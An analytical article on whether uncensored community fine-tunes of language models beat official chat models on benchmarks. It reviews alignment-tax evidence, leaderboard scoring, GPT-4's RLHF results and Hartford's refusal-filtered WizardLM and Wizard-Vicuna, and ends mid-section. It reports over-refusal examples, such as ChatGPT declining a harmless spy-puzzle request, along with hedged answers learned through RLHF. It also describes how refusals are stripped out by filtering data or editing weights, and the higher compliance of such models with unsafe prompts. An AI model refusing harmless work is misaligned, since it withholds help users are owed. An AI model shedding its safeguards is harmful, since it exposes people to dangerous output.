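# Do uncensored community fine-tunes outperform official chat models?

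## What an uncensored fine-tune is and how models are scored

An uncensored fine-tune is a version of an existing language model, trained further so that it rarely refuses requests. Most are built from open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download and change. Hobbyists and small companies have published them since 2023, mainly on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Some users believe that a model without refusals is also smarter. This is hard to test because an uncensored fine-tune usually differs from the official chat model in much more than its refusals, and because people can mean different things when they call one model better than another.

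10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, most of them small enough to run on a home computer. The count relies on keyword searches and one pass by an AI classifier, which nobody checked against human judgement, and it excludes models from 2023.

### From base model to assistant

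A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable answers. Some then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly.

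*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did both. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked competing answers to other prompts. The researchers used those rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of the unmodified GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

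A model can learn to refuse at either stage, since a contractor may write a refusal as an example or rank one above a harmful answer. The large companies train models to do this deliberately. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes large numbers of workers who teach models when and how to refuse.

The makers of community models had no such workforce. In 2023 they typically sent questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT and saved the answers as instruction data. Eric Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that ChatGPT had declined some of the questions, the refusals went into the dataset, and the new model learned from them when to refuse and in what words. He gives an example from the data for WizardLM, a community model built on Llama. The request was to play a spy and hide a short message in the last letters of some quotations about success. ChatGPT declined on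 the ground that espionage is illegal or unethical. This is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of something harmless, and WizardLM could learn it from the data without anyone deciding that it should.

Hartford's remedy was refusal filtering, or deleting refusals and moralising from the dataset before training on the rest. Other makers train a finished assistant not to refuse. The term "uncensored fine-tune" covers models made either way. 10a Labs' count also includes models whose makers suppressed refusals by editing the weights directly.

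Why would anyone expect refusals to cost ability? The idea has a respectable ancestor in the alignment tax, the capability that a model loses because its makers trained it to behave as they want. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for a loss they had measured themselves. After RLHF their models scored below GPT-3 on several public tests, among them two that later appeared on Hugging Face's leaderboard, HellaSwag and DROP. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the tax as a subtraction:

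$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A positive result means that safety training lowered the model's score.

The subtraction measures the loss from the whole training, and refusals are only one part of that training. Ouyang and colleagues also saw losses in translation from French to English, a task that gives a model little reason to refuse. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports a larger and more recent drop on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions. The base model of Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 points and Meta's official assistant version scored 4.92. Hugging Face wonders whether Meta's unusually extensive instruction training caused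 the drop. So an alignment tax can be substantial even when it is unclear whether refusals contributed to it.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

When people say that a model is smarter, they usually mean that it scores higher on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics or reading. In this sense, the claim that uncensored models are smarter is surprising and needs evidence.

A model can also outperform another by answering more sensitive requests. Uncensored models win easily on this measure because they were built for it. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Replies that complied only in part also counted, so the percentage measures willingness to answer rather than accuracy.

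Models are also scored by user preference, and users dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, so voters object partly to the moral stance and not just to the missing answer. They penalised refusals less when the prompt really was about something illegal or highly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

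Votes like these combine the effect of refusal with every other difference between two models. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, separated them by using the randomness in models' responses. In large conversation logs, the same model sometimes refuses one user and answers another who sent a nearly identical prompt. Kireyev compared how often users in each group sent another message. Thirteen sets of conversations were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no distinguishable effect. Because each comparison uses a single model, differences in ability cannot explain the reductions.

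A weaker model can therefore win votes by answering when a stronger one refuses. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found a similar pattern in votes from the same site, by then called LMArena. The companies' closed models gave better replies overall but refused more, which let lower-quality open models compete for the risky prompts. Someone who switches to an uncensored model after repeated refusals may rightly find it more useful, but they can't infer from that how either model would do on a chemistry exam.

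### Two kinds of comparison

Most of the evidence about test scores comes from same-base comparisons, in which two developers each train an assistant from the same base model and someone compares the results. Sharing a base removes the largest difference between models, which is what they learned in their original training. The assistants can still differ in the amount and quality of their instruction data, which model wrote the answers in that data, whether they had any RLHF, and how long they were trained. If the uncensored fine-tune scores two points higher than the official chat model, refusals may have lowered the official model's score. But the fine-tune may instead have been trained on better worked solutions to school maths problems, which would have raised its score by the same two points even with every refusal left in.

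The comparison is better controlled when both models were trained on nearly the same data, as WizardLM and Hartford's retrained version of it were. Even then, the filtered dataset is smaller, and filtering out moralising may also remove good answers.

A before-and-after comparison takes one finished model, modifies a copy to refuse less, and tests both. The two versions share the same base model, instruction data and RLHF, but the comparison doesn't control for other effects of the modification. Further fine-tuning on willing answers also teaches the model their content and style, and editing the weights directly may damage unrelated abilities. A small gain and a small loss can cancel out and look like no effect.

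Comparing a model before and after its refusals are removed shows whether they are holding its ability down now, but it also can't show how the model would have performed if it had never been taught to refuse. If safety training made a model worse at chemistry, for example, removing the refusals might not restore that ability. Measuring the full effect requires a copy from before the safety training, which is the reference that *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) calls for. The paper examines how much safety training reduces usefulness on harmless requests, and it compares each safety-trained model with an unaligned one so that weaknesses the model already had don't count as part of the loss.

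### What the leaderboard tested

Many of the scores in this dispute come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. It opened in 2023, and its first version covered about 7,400 models. It initially used four benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) announced the addition of Winogrande, GSM8K and DROP.

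| Test | What it measures | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Knowledge of school science | Log-likelihood |
| HellaSwag | Picking the plausible next step in a series of actions | Log-likelihood |
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | Log-likelihood |
| TruthfulQA | Preferring true answers to common misconceptions | Log-likelihood |
| Winogrande | Deciding which of two words fits a gap in a sentence | Log-likelihood |
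| GSM8K | Solving grade-school maths problems | Generative |
| DROP | Counting, sorting or calculating from a Wikipedia paragraph | Generative |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one for uncensored models. In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator checks which of the listed options the model assigns the highest probability, and the model writes nothing. In generative scoring, the model writes a reply and the evaluator marks it.

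### One question, scored both ways

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a sample MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, which is correct, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through hexokinase, and (D) through a different family of transporters. In the simplest form of log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator feeds in the question and the options, followed by the word "Answer:", and looks at the probability the model gives each letter as the next token (a word or piece of a word).

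In an extreme case with invented figures, one model is so prone to refusing that it puts 60% of its probability on a word that would begin a refusal. The other model is identical except that this tendency has been removed, and the 60% is spread over the four answer letters in proportion to their existing probabilities.

| Next token | Refusing model | Logarithm | Without the habit | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
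| A (correct) | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| C | 0.06 | −2.81 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| D | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Start of a refusal | 0.60 | ignored | 0 | ignored |

Both models get the mark, because A is the highest of the four letters in each case and the evaluator never looks at the bottom row. The same holds for any figures. If $r$ is the probability of starting a refusal and $q_A$ is the probability of A when the model does not refuse, then the score for A is

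$$\log[(1-r)\,q_A] = \log(1-r) + \log q_A$$

The term $\log(1-r)$ is the same for all four options, so it cannot change their order.

Some versions of the method add up the log probabilities over the full text of each option and divide by its length. The shared term then no longer cancels exactly, so a strong habit of refusing could change the result when a long option and a short one have close scores. But the model still writes no reply that could be marked as a refusal. The training could lower the score by changing the $q$ values themselves, leaving the model less sure that GLUT4 is the answer, which would be an alignment tax in the proper sense.

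Under generative scoring, the refusing model would most likely open with an apology, never name a letter and get no credit. This happened when Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, had Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model write out its answers to MMLU. The model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject.

Yet the same model did better overall when they marked its written answers (41.0%) than when they used the probability of the first token (34.9%). The two methods gave different answers to about half of the questions. A chat model often begins with a pleasantry such as "Sure", so the probabilities of the answer letters at the first token are a poor guide to what it goes on to write. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that marking the text generally gives higher MMLU scores. Log-likelihood scoring therefore prevents an official chat model from losing marks by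 refusing, but may also underrate it because of how it opens its answers. It is unclear how far this applies to the leaderboard, because Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, whereas Hugging Face put five before each MMLU question. The first version of the leaderboard also did not support chat templates, the conversational layout in which assistants learn to answer.

Generative scoring can also go wrong because of how the software processes answers. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face's post-mortem on DROP, reports that the software ended every answer at the first full stop, so that 12.25 became 12, and failed to recognise a correct number if a line break followed it. Hugging Face withdrew the test within weeks of adding it. On GSM8K, the software stopped at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models. A low generative score can therefore come from a refusal,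 a wrong answer or an answer cut off at a punctuation mark, and readers need the written replies to tell which.

Even two log-likelihood scores may not be comparable. Hugging Face tested the largest of the original Llama models, a base model, on MMLU and got 63.6% by comparing the likelihoods of the four answer letters, but 48.8% by comparing those of the full answer texts. If an uncensored fine-tune's score and an official model's score come from different sources, the scoring method alone can therefore produce a gap of about 15 points, apart from any effect of refusals.

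## The 2023 argument and its evidence from GPT-4

In Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models*, Mohit Pandey argued that refusals hold models back. Pandey's evidence was that uncensored models were climbing the Open LLM Leaderboard, that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was better before OpenAI applied RLHF, and that LIMA, a Meta model with no RLHF, beat GPT-4 in 43% of cases. Pandey concluded that alignment makes models less capable, so models without it should do better. Pandey calls this loss an alignment tax and blames much of it on RLHF.

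Nearly all of this evidence comes from other sources, so it is easy to check. The leaderboard premise has a problem regardless of the scores. Pandey's example is Hartford's Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which was "competing with LLaMa and Falcon". But the original Llama was a base model with no refusal training, so an uncensored fine-tune that beats it shows that instruction data helps. The fair comparison is with the original Wizard-Vicuna, which was trained on the same kind of data with the refusals left in.

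### What Hartford argued

Hartford's essay gives four reasons for wanting uncensored models, but he did not argue that removing refusals makes a model smarter. First, people belong to different cultures and political camps, and he sees no reason why they should all get OpenAI's values. Second, he says refusals block legitimate work, such as writing a novel whose characters do terrible things. Third, he owns his computer, so he thinks the software on it should do what he wants, as his toaster does. The fourth reason, which he calls composability, is that anyone who wants to build their own values into an assistant needs to start from one without built-in values.

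All four arguments are about what a model will do and who decides. The second comes closest to a claim about performance, though the novelist gains only a more willing assistant. Hartford grants that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes.

In a follow-up post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published GPT-4's argument against him. One of its objections was that compliance should not be the only measure of usefulness, because a compliant answer can still be inaccurate. Hartford then asked for a counter-rebuttal, which included the response that what counts as accurate is often subjective, but neither text contained any test scores.

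### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

Pandey argues from the premise that OpenAI's own paper shows GPT-4 was more accurate, more factual and more confident before RLHF. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not support the claim about accuracy. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%.

The later model was a snapshot from 1 March 2023, two weeks before release, so its refusal training was presumably almost complete. The scoring was also generative. The model wrote an explanation for each question and then chose a letter, so a refusal would have lost the mark.

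| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier (theory) | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AMC 12 (school maths contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Average of all 28 | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After RLHF, GPT-4's scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Most of the large changes amount to a few questions. In microeconomics, for example, the model got 23 right instead of 27. The drop of 3.2 points on the medical exam is harder to dismiss because it means about 35 more wrong answers, yet the average gives that exam the same weight as a maths contest with 25 questions. Weighting the exams by number of questions turns the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2, which is still close to zero.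 Someone who wanted GPT-4 only for medicine could fairly point to a loss, but the results don't show a general decline.

The comparison leaves out essays and other written answers. OpenAI thought it was hard to compare the two models fairly on those, because its way of collecting them probably favours a model that can follow instructions.

The premise is backwards for factuality. On TruthfulQA, the leaderboard's test of common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF.

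The remark about confidence does have something behind it, which is a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

About 80% of the answers to which a model gives a probability of 80% should be correct. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time, so its confidence was of little use for spotting wrong answers.

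OpenAI checked calibration on part of MMLU by comparing the probability the model gave to each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The base model's probabilities were close to the true rates, but they were much further off after post-training (all the training after the model had learned to predict text, including RLHF).

This is a real drawback, but it can occur without changing the exam score. Two models could each get 74 questions out of 100 right, with one giving every answer a probability of 74% and the other 95%. The second model's users would have a worse idea of when to double-check. So the base model's probabilities were a better guide to how far to trust its answers, and Pandey's "more confident" is a garbled version of that.

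### The unicorn

The best-known evidence that safety training damaged GPT-4 is a series of drawings. Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher, had access to GPT-4 before its release. On the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he describes asking it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing pictures from code. The model was trained mainly on text, and Bubeck was confident that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for it to copy. The drawing was abstract and imperfect, but the horn, the tail and the other parts were in place. He took this as a sign that the model understood what a unicorn is.

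The claim that GPT-4's drawings got worse comes from a talk Bubeck gave at MIT on 22 March 2023, according to *GPT4 experiments*, a short blog post recommending the talk. In Analytics India Magazine, Pandey reports Bubeck as saying that the drawings became significantly worse after OpenAI aligned the model for safety.

Bubeck's account deserves some weight because he was well placed to notice a change. But it rests on one kind of drawing, judged by eye, and a model's attempts at the same drawing vary. He also couldn't separate the effects of safety training from those of whatever else OpenAI was doing at the time. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that the company spent about six months making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use. Drawing a unicorn is also a harmless request, and the model was still attempting it. If the drawings did get worse, the cause must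 have been some side effect of training rather than refusals.

The anecdote and the exam results may both be right, because they compare different things. Nathan Labenz, whom OpenAI had asked to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that an early version did whatever the user asked, with "no refusal, no chiding". That version seems to have been trained to follow instructions but not yet to refuse any. It might have drawn better than both the base model and the released one. OpenAI's before-and-after table doesn't include it, so nobody outside the company can say how it would have done on the exams.

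Pandey also mentions Reddit users who felt that ChatGPT had deteriorated as OpenAI added restrictions. *Yeah, GPT-4 Got Worse* reports that its writer at first suspected the novelty had worn off. In June he repeated some questions he had put to GPT-4 at its launch in March, and found the new answers strikingly worse. Some users thought safety training was the cause, because it makes a model sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, and the model loses information about unrelated topics when it lumps them together. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they offered no measurements to support it.

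Measuring the decline was also difficult. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticises a study that seemed to confirm it. The study asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. If a model that couldn't test for primes switched from always answering yes to always answering no, its score would have dropped from full marks to zero. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a researcher named McKeown suggests that OpenAI may have harmed other abilities while limiting what the model could say. She also suggests other possible causes, such as low-quality training data.

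### What LIMA's 43% measured

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest of the original Llama models on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. They then gave 300 prompts to the resulting model, also called LIMA, and to several well-known assistants, and asked crowd workers which reply was better or whether neither was significantly better.

Pandey writes that LIMA outperformed GPT-4 in 43% of cases, but that figure includes ties. The workers preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57%. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge instead, it rated LIMA's replies above its own 19% of the time.

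LIMA did better against DaVinci003, another OpenAI model trained with RLHF, giving replies that were at least as good 65% of the time. This statistic would have suited Pandey's purpose better, since it shows that a model without RLHF could compete with one that had it. But the two had different base models, so the result may be due more to Llama than to the absence of RLHF.

LIMA isn't an uncensored model either, as Pandey partly admits. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples had toxic or malicious prompts, and the researchers answered these with full or partial refusals and an explanation. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely 80% of the time.

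These votes also don't measure accuracy. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained with the LIMA recipe to one fine-tuned on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. The maths model was far more accurate on GSM8K, but when GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged the two sets of answers using LIMA's own instructions, the LIMA-style model won more often, even though many of its answers were wrong.

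Zhou and colleagues proposed, based on LIMA, that a model learns almost all its knowledge in its original training, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. This is in tension with Pandey's conclusion. If Zhou and colleagues are right, alignment adds little knowledge but probably doesn't destroy much either, so an uncensored fine-tune and an official chat model built on the same base should know roughly the same things.

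### The original alignment tax

Better support for the idea that alignment can cost ability comes from the tax that Ouyang and colleagues measured in 2022, which Pandey does not cite. These are the scores of their largest models after each stage of training, on the four tests where they reported a tax and with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | RLHF with text prediction mixed in |
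|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (calculating from a paragraph) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The losses on reading comprehension and translation were large. The HellaSwag score had already dropped after the model learned from written examples, while the DROP score dropped only with reinforcement learning.

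The repair, mixing in text prediction, added a final term to what the training rewarded. In simplified notation, training tried to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the predicted human rating of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term with $\beta$ penalises the model for drifting away from its state before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The last term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data well. Plain RLHF sets $\gamma$ to zero. The last column of the table shows the results with a positive $\gamma$, and the contractors liked those answers about as much as before. The researchers also tried penalising drift more heavily, but the losses remained even when they raised $\beta$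 to 100 times its usual value on their smallest model.

The repair recovered little of the loss on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1 and the repaired model 15.2. Other scores, including those on TruthfulQA, improved with RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues worried that the alignment tax would encourage people to use models that are unaligned but more capable. But they did not train their own models to refuse, leaving that for later work. During training they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and the finished models usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. Refusals can therefore hardly explain the tax that gave Pandey's argument its name.

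### From RLHF to refusals

RLHF can also make answers worse without making the model refuse. Ouyang and colleagues asked their model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed some factors that might matter. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to hedge, even when the answer was obvious, because their contractors had rewarded caution. A user would find this reply worse than a plain answer, but refusal filtering might not remove it because it isn't a refusal.

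RLHF can also reduce refusals. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 both for declining harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. An early version declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one disapproved of smoking but suggested several places to buy cheap cigarettes.

Another side effect is a loss of variety. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* describes how models become less creative after RLHF or ordinary instruction training, so that their writing starts to sound the same and some even avoid poems that don't rhyme. A novelist may well notice this before any drop in exam scores. But community models trained on ChatGPT's answers could pick up the same problem, even if the refusals were removed from the training data.

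Pandey also cites research on reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, to argue that RLHF can harm a model's true performance. This happens when training optimizes too heavily for the predicted rating, which is an imperfect guide to the real one. The problem can arise with any kind of answer, so it is a reason to be careful with RLHF in general.

RLHF does several things at once, so GPT-4's nearly unchanged exam average doesn't show how refusal training alone affected its performance. OpenAI's figures are consistent with refusal training lowering the score by 2 points while the rest of RLHF raised it by 2.3, but also with refusal training having no effect.

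These results also come from models of 2022 and 2023, and the balance between training stages may be different now. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning for maths lowered a model's scores by 4 to 8 points on average across six tests of other abilities, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. The rewards were based on maths rather than human ratings, so the result doesn't show that RLHF preserves other abilities. It does suggest that uncensored fine-tunes may lose some abilities too, because hobbyists usually make them with supervised fine-tuning.

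Alignment may also help with some tasks. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) tested whether uncensored models would be more objective at detecting hate speech, on the theory that moral guardrails might bias a model's judgement. The censored models did better, with 78.7% accuracy against 64.1%. Like the GPT-4 results, the study compared whole models, so it can't isolate the effect of refusals.

A before-and-after comparison comes closer, and the "Safety Tax" experiments of 2025 made one. In 2023 the nearest thing was Hartford's retrained WizardLM.

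## WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna retrained without refusals

Hartford made an uncensored WizardLM by deleting as many refusals and biased answers as he could from its instruction data and training the same base model on the rest with the original procedure. He did the same with Wizard-Vicuna, another community model built on Llama. Neither original is an official chat model, since Meta made only the base model. But both had learned refusals from ChatGPT's answers, so the retrained versions should score higher if refusals make a model less capable.

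The uncensored Wizard-Vicuna scored slightly higher than the original on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while the uncensored WizardLM scored much lower than its original.

### What the filter deleted

In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built their data from the 52,000 instructions behind Alpaca, an earlier model from Stanford. They had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction to make it harder, or replace it with a rarer one on a similar subject. For example, "1+1=?" could become a question about when 1+1 does not equal 2. They repeated this for four rounds and had ChatGPT write the answers. The file they released for WizardLM contains 70,000 instructions with answers.

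In May 2023, Willison, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, compared that file with Hartford's version. Hartford's had 54,974 examples, so the filter had removed 15,026, or 21%. (Confusingly, the filtered file is the one with "unfiltered" in its name.)

It would be surprising if a fifth of the answers had been refusals, and Willison found deleted examples that were not. In one, the instruction was to find the most frequent digit in a text, but the text was missing. ChatGPT apologised and asked for it, which is what a good assistant should do. The filter deleted any example whose answer contained a phrase from a list, and some of those phrases are ordinary wording that can easily appear in a full answer.

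The file sizes also make it seem likely that the filter removed many full answers. The deleted examples take up 34 MB and the remaining ones 95 MB, or about 2,300 characters per deleted example and 1,700 per remaining one. Refusals are usually short, so the deleted examples should have been shorter on average if they were mostly refusals. A long answer is more likely to contain a listed phrase. Some of the extra length may be in the instructions, however.

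The original data may also have contained fewer refusals than expected. Xu and colleagues discarded a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT's reply was short and apologetic, which they took as a sign that it couldn't handle the task. The missing-text example shows that this rule didn't catch everything, but it probably removed some refusals before Hartford began. That would make the two versions of WizardLM differ less in this respect.

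The retrained model was therefore trained on fewer refusals than the original, but also on fewer examples in total, fewer long ones, and fewer in which the assistant points out that something is missing. The mix of subjects may have changed too, which can affect performance. When Xu and colleagues built a version of their dataset from a different set of starting instructions, the share of maths instructions fell from 11.8% to 4.3%, and the resulting model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, fell from 37.15 to 31.46.

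The training wasn't identical either. Hartford followed the WizardLM procedure as closely as he could, with the same learning rate and three passes through the data. But he had less data and, by his published settings for the 7-billion-parameter model, used twice as many examples per weight update. His model therefore received about 1,300 updates instead of 3,300. Hartford thought the batch settings would not affect quality, and he may be right, but this comparison can't confirm it.

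### The Wizard-Vicuna pair

Both versions of Wizard-Vicuna, the original and Hartford's, have 13 billion parameters. Each version's scores come from its Hugging Face page.

| Test | Original | Uncensored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.69 | 58.96 | +4.27 |
| HellaSwag | 79.18 | 81.95 | +2.77 |
| MMLU | 48.88 | 47.92 | −0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.62 | 51.69 | +2.07 |
| Winogrande | 74.82 | 75.69 | +0.87 |
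| GSM8K | 9.17 | 8.64 | −0.53 |
| DROP | 10.13 | 21.79 | +11.66 |
| Average of all seven | 46.64 | 49.52 | +2.88 |
| Average without DROP | 52.73 | 54.14 | +1.41 |

The uncensored version scores higher on five of the seven tests. This is the best evidence in either pair that removing refusals makes a model smarter, and it concerns the model Pandey used as an example. But more than half of the lead comes from DROP, which tests counting and calculating from a paragraph.

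The remaining gains are mostly on ARC and HellaSwag. The two versions score about the same on GSM8K and MMLU, with a slight drop on MMLU. Because MMLU is the broadest of these tests, one would expect a gain there too if refusals had been suppressing the model's knowledge in general.

The gains on ARC and HellaSwag are also unlikely to come from questions that the original refused to answer, because the leaderboard scores both by comparing the log-likelihoods of the given options. A strong habit of refusing could change the result when a long option and a short one have close scores, but the evaluator puts 25 worked examples before each ARC question and 10 before each HellaSwag question. After so many plain answers to harmless questions, the probability of starting a refusal should be tiny. Even a 1% probability would change each option's log probability by about 0.01 at most. If the filtering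 did cause the gains, it must have changed the relative probabilities the model assigns to the answers.

On his page for the uncensored version, Hartford doesn't say how many responses he deleted, so WizardLM's 21% may be a poor estimate of how much data he removed from Wizard-Vicuna.

### Why the DROP scores are unreliable

DROP's faults affected every model, not just these two. Hugging Face became suspicious when the great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else.

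In one example from the investigation, the right answer was 10. The model wrote 10, then left a blank line and began a new passage about a 2011 census, imitating the layout of the worked examples in its prompt. The software didn't recognise the 10 because of the line break, so the model got no credit.

Fixing that would have solved only half of the problem. DROP gives partial credit using a score called F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer) with recall $R$ (the share of the right answer's words that the model produced):

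$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reply contained seven distinct words and numbers after the software tidied it up. If the software had recognised the 10, recall would have been 1 but precision only 1/7, for an F1 score of 0.25. The model would have lost three quarters of the mark because it kept writing after a correct answer.

The software let every model write until its first full stop, so a model could carry on past its answer. This lowered the scores of high-quality models most, because they were better at imitating the layout and so more likely to begin another passage. The same rule cut decimals short, so none of the five models that Hugging Face examined closely got a decimal answer right. When the investigators cut the existing answers at the first line break instead, the DROP scores agreed well with the models' other results. This was only an approximation, because it couldn't restore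 the missing decimals. A proper correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, which was very expensive, so Hugging Face removed the test.

The uncensored Wizard-Vicuna's DROP score may therefore have doubled only because the model stopped sooner after each answer. Retraining could easily cause that change without improving the model's arithmetic. The model may instead have really improved, and the DROP score alone can't rule that out, but its score on GSM8K, the other test involving calculation, did not rise.

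### How much could be luck?

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The original Wizard-Vicuna answered 641 of the 1,172 ARC questions correctly and the uncensored version answered 691, a lead of 50 questions, or 4.27 percentage points. These counts are inferred from an archived table on Hugging Face, which gives scores to six decimal places that are whole multiples of 1/1,172.

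With $p$ = 0.5469, the original's standard error is 1.45 points, and the uncensored version's is 1.44. For the difference between two independent scores, the errors combine as

$$\sqrt{1.45^2 + 1.44^2} \approx 2.0$$

The lead on ARC is about 2.1 standard errors, so the 95% range runs from roughly 0.3 to 8.3 points, which just excludes zero. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its scores are much more precise.

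| | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,172 | about 14,000 |
| Standard error of one score | 1.4 to 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Wizard-Vicuna: uncensored minus original | +4.3 | −1.0 |
| WizardLM 13B: uncensored minus original | −6.3 | −8.9 |

For Wizard-Vicuna, the drop on MMLU is about 1.6 standard errors, which could well be chance.

This calculation is cautious because it treats the two scores as independent, when in fact both models answered the same questions. A question that is easy for one is usually easy for the other, so much of the luck cancels out. The more exact formula uses $d$, the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, and $\Delta$, the difference between their scores:

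$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

If $d$ were 20%, for example, the standard error of the difference would fall to 1.3 points on ARC and 0.4 on MMLU. Both the gain on ARC and the loss on MMLU would then be hard to attribute to chance. Finding the true value of $d$ would require the models' answers to each question.

Neither formula accounts for random variation between training runs. Training the same model twice on the same data, in a different random order, produces two slightly different models. Each Wizard-Vicuna score comes from a single trained model, so part of the 4.27 points might have appeared even if Hartford had deleted nothing.

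### The WizardLM pair

The results for the 13-billion-parameter WizardLM models show the opposite, and much more strongly. The uncensored model's scores come from Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automated post that copies leaderboard results to the model's page. The scores for the original, version 1.0, come from a similar Hugging Face post.

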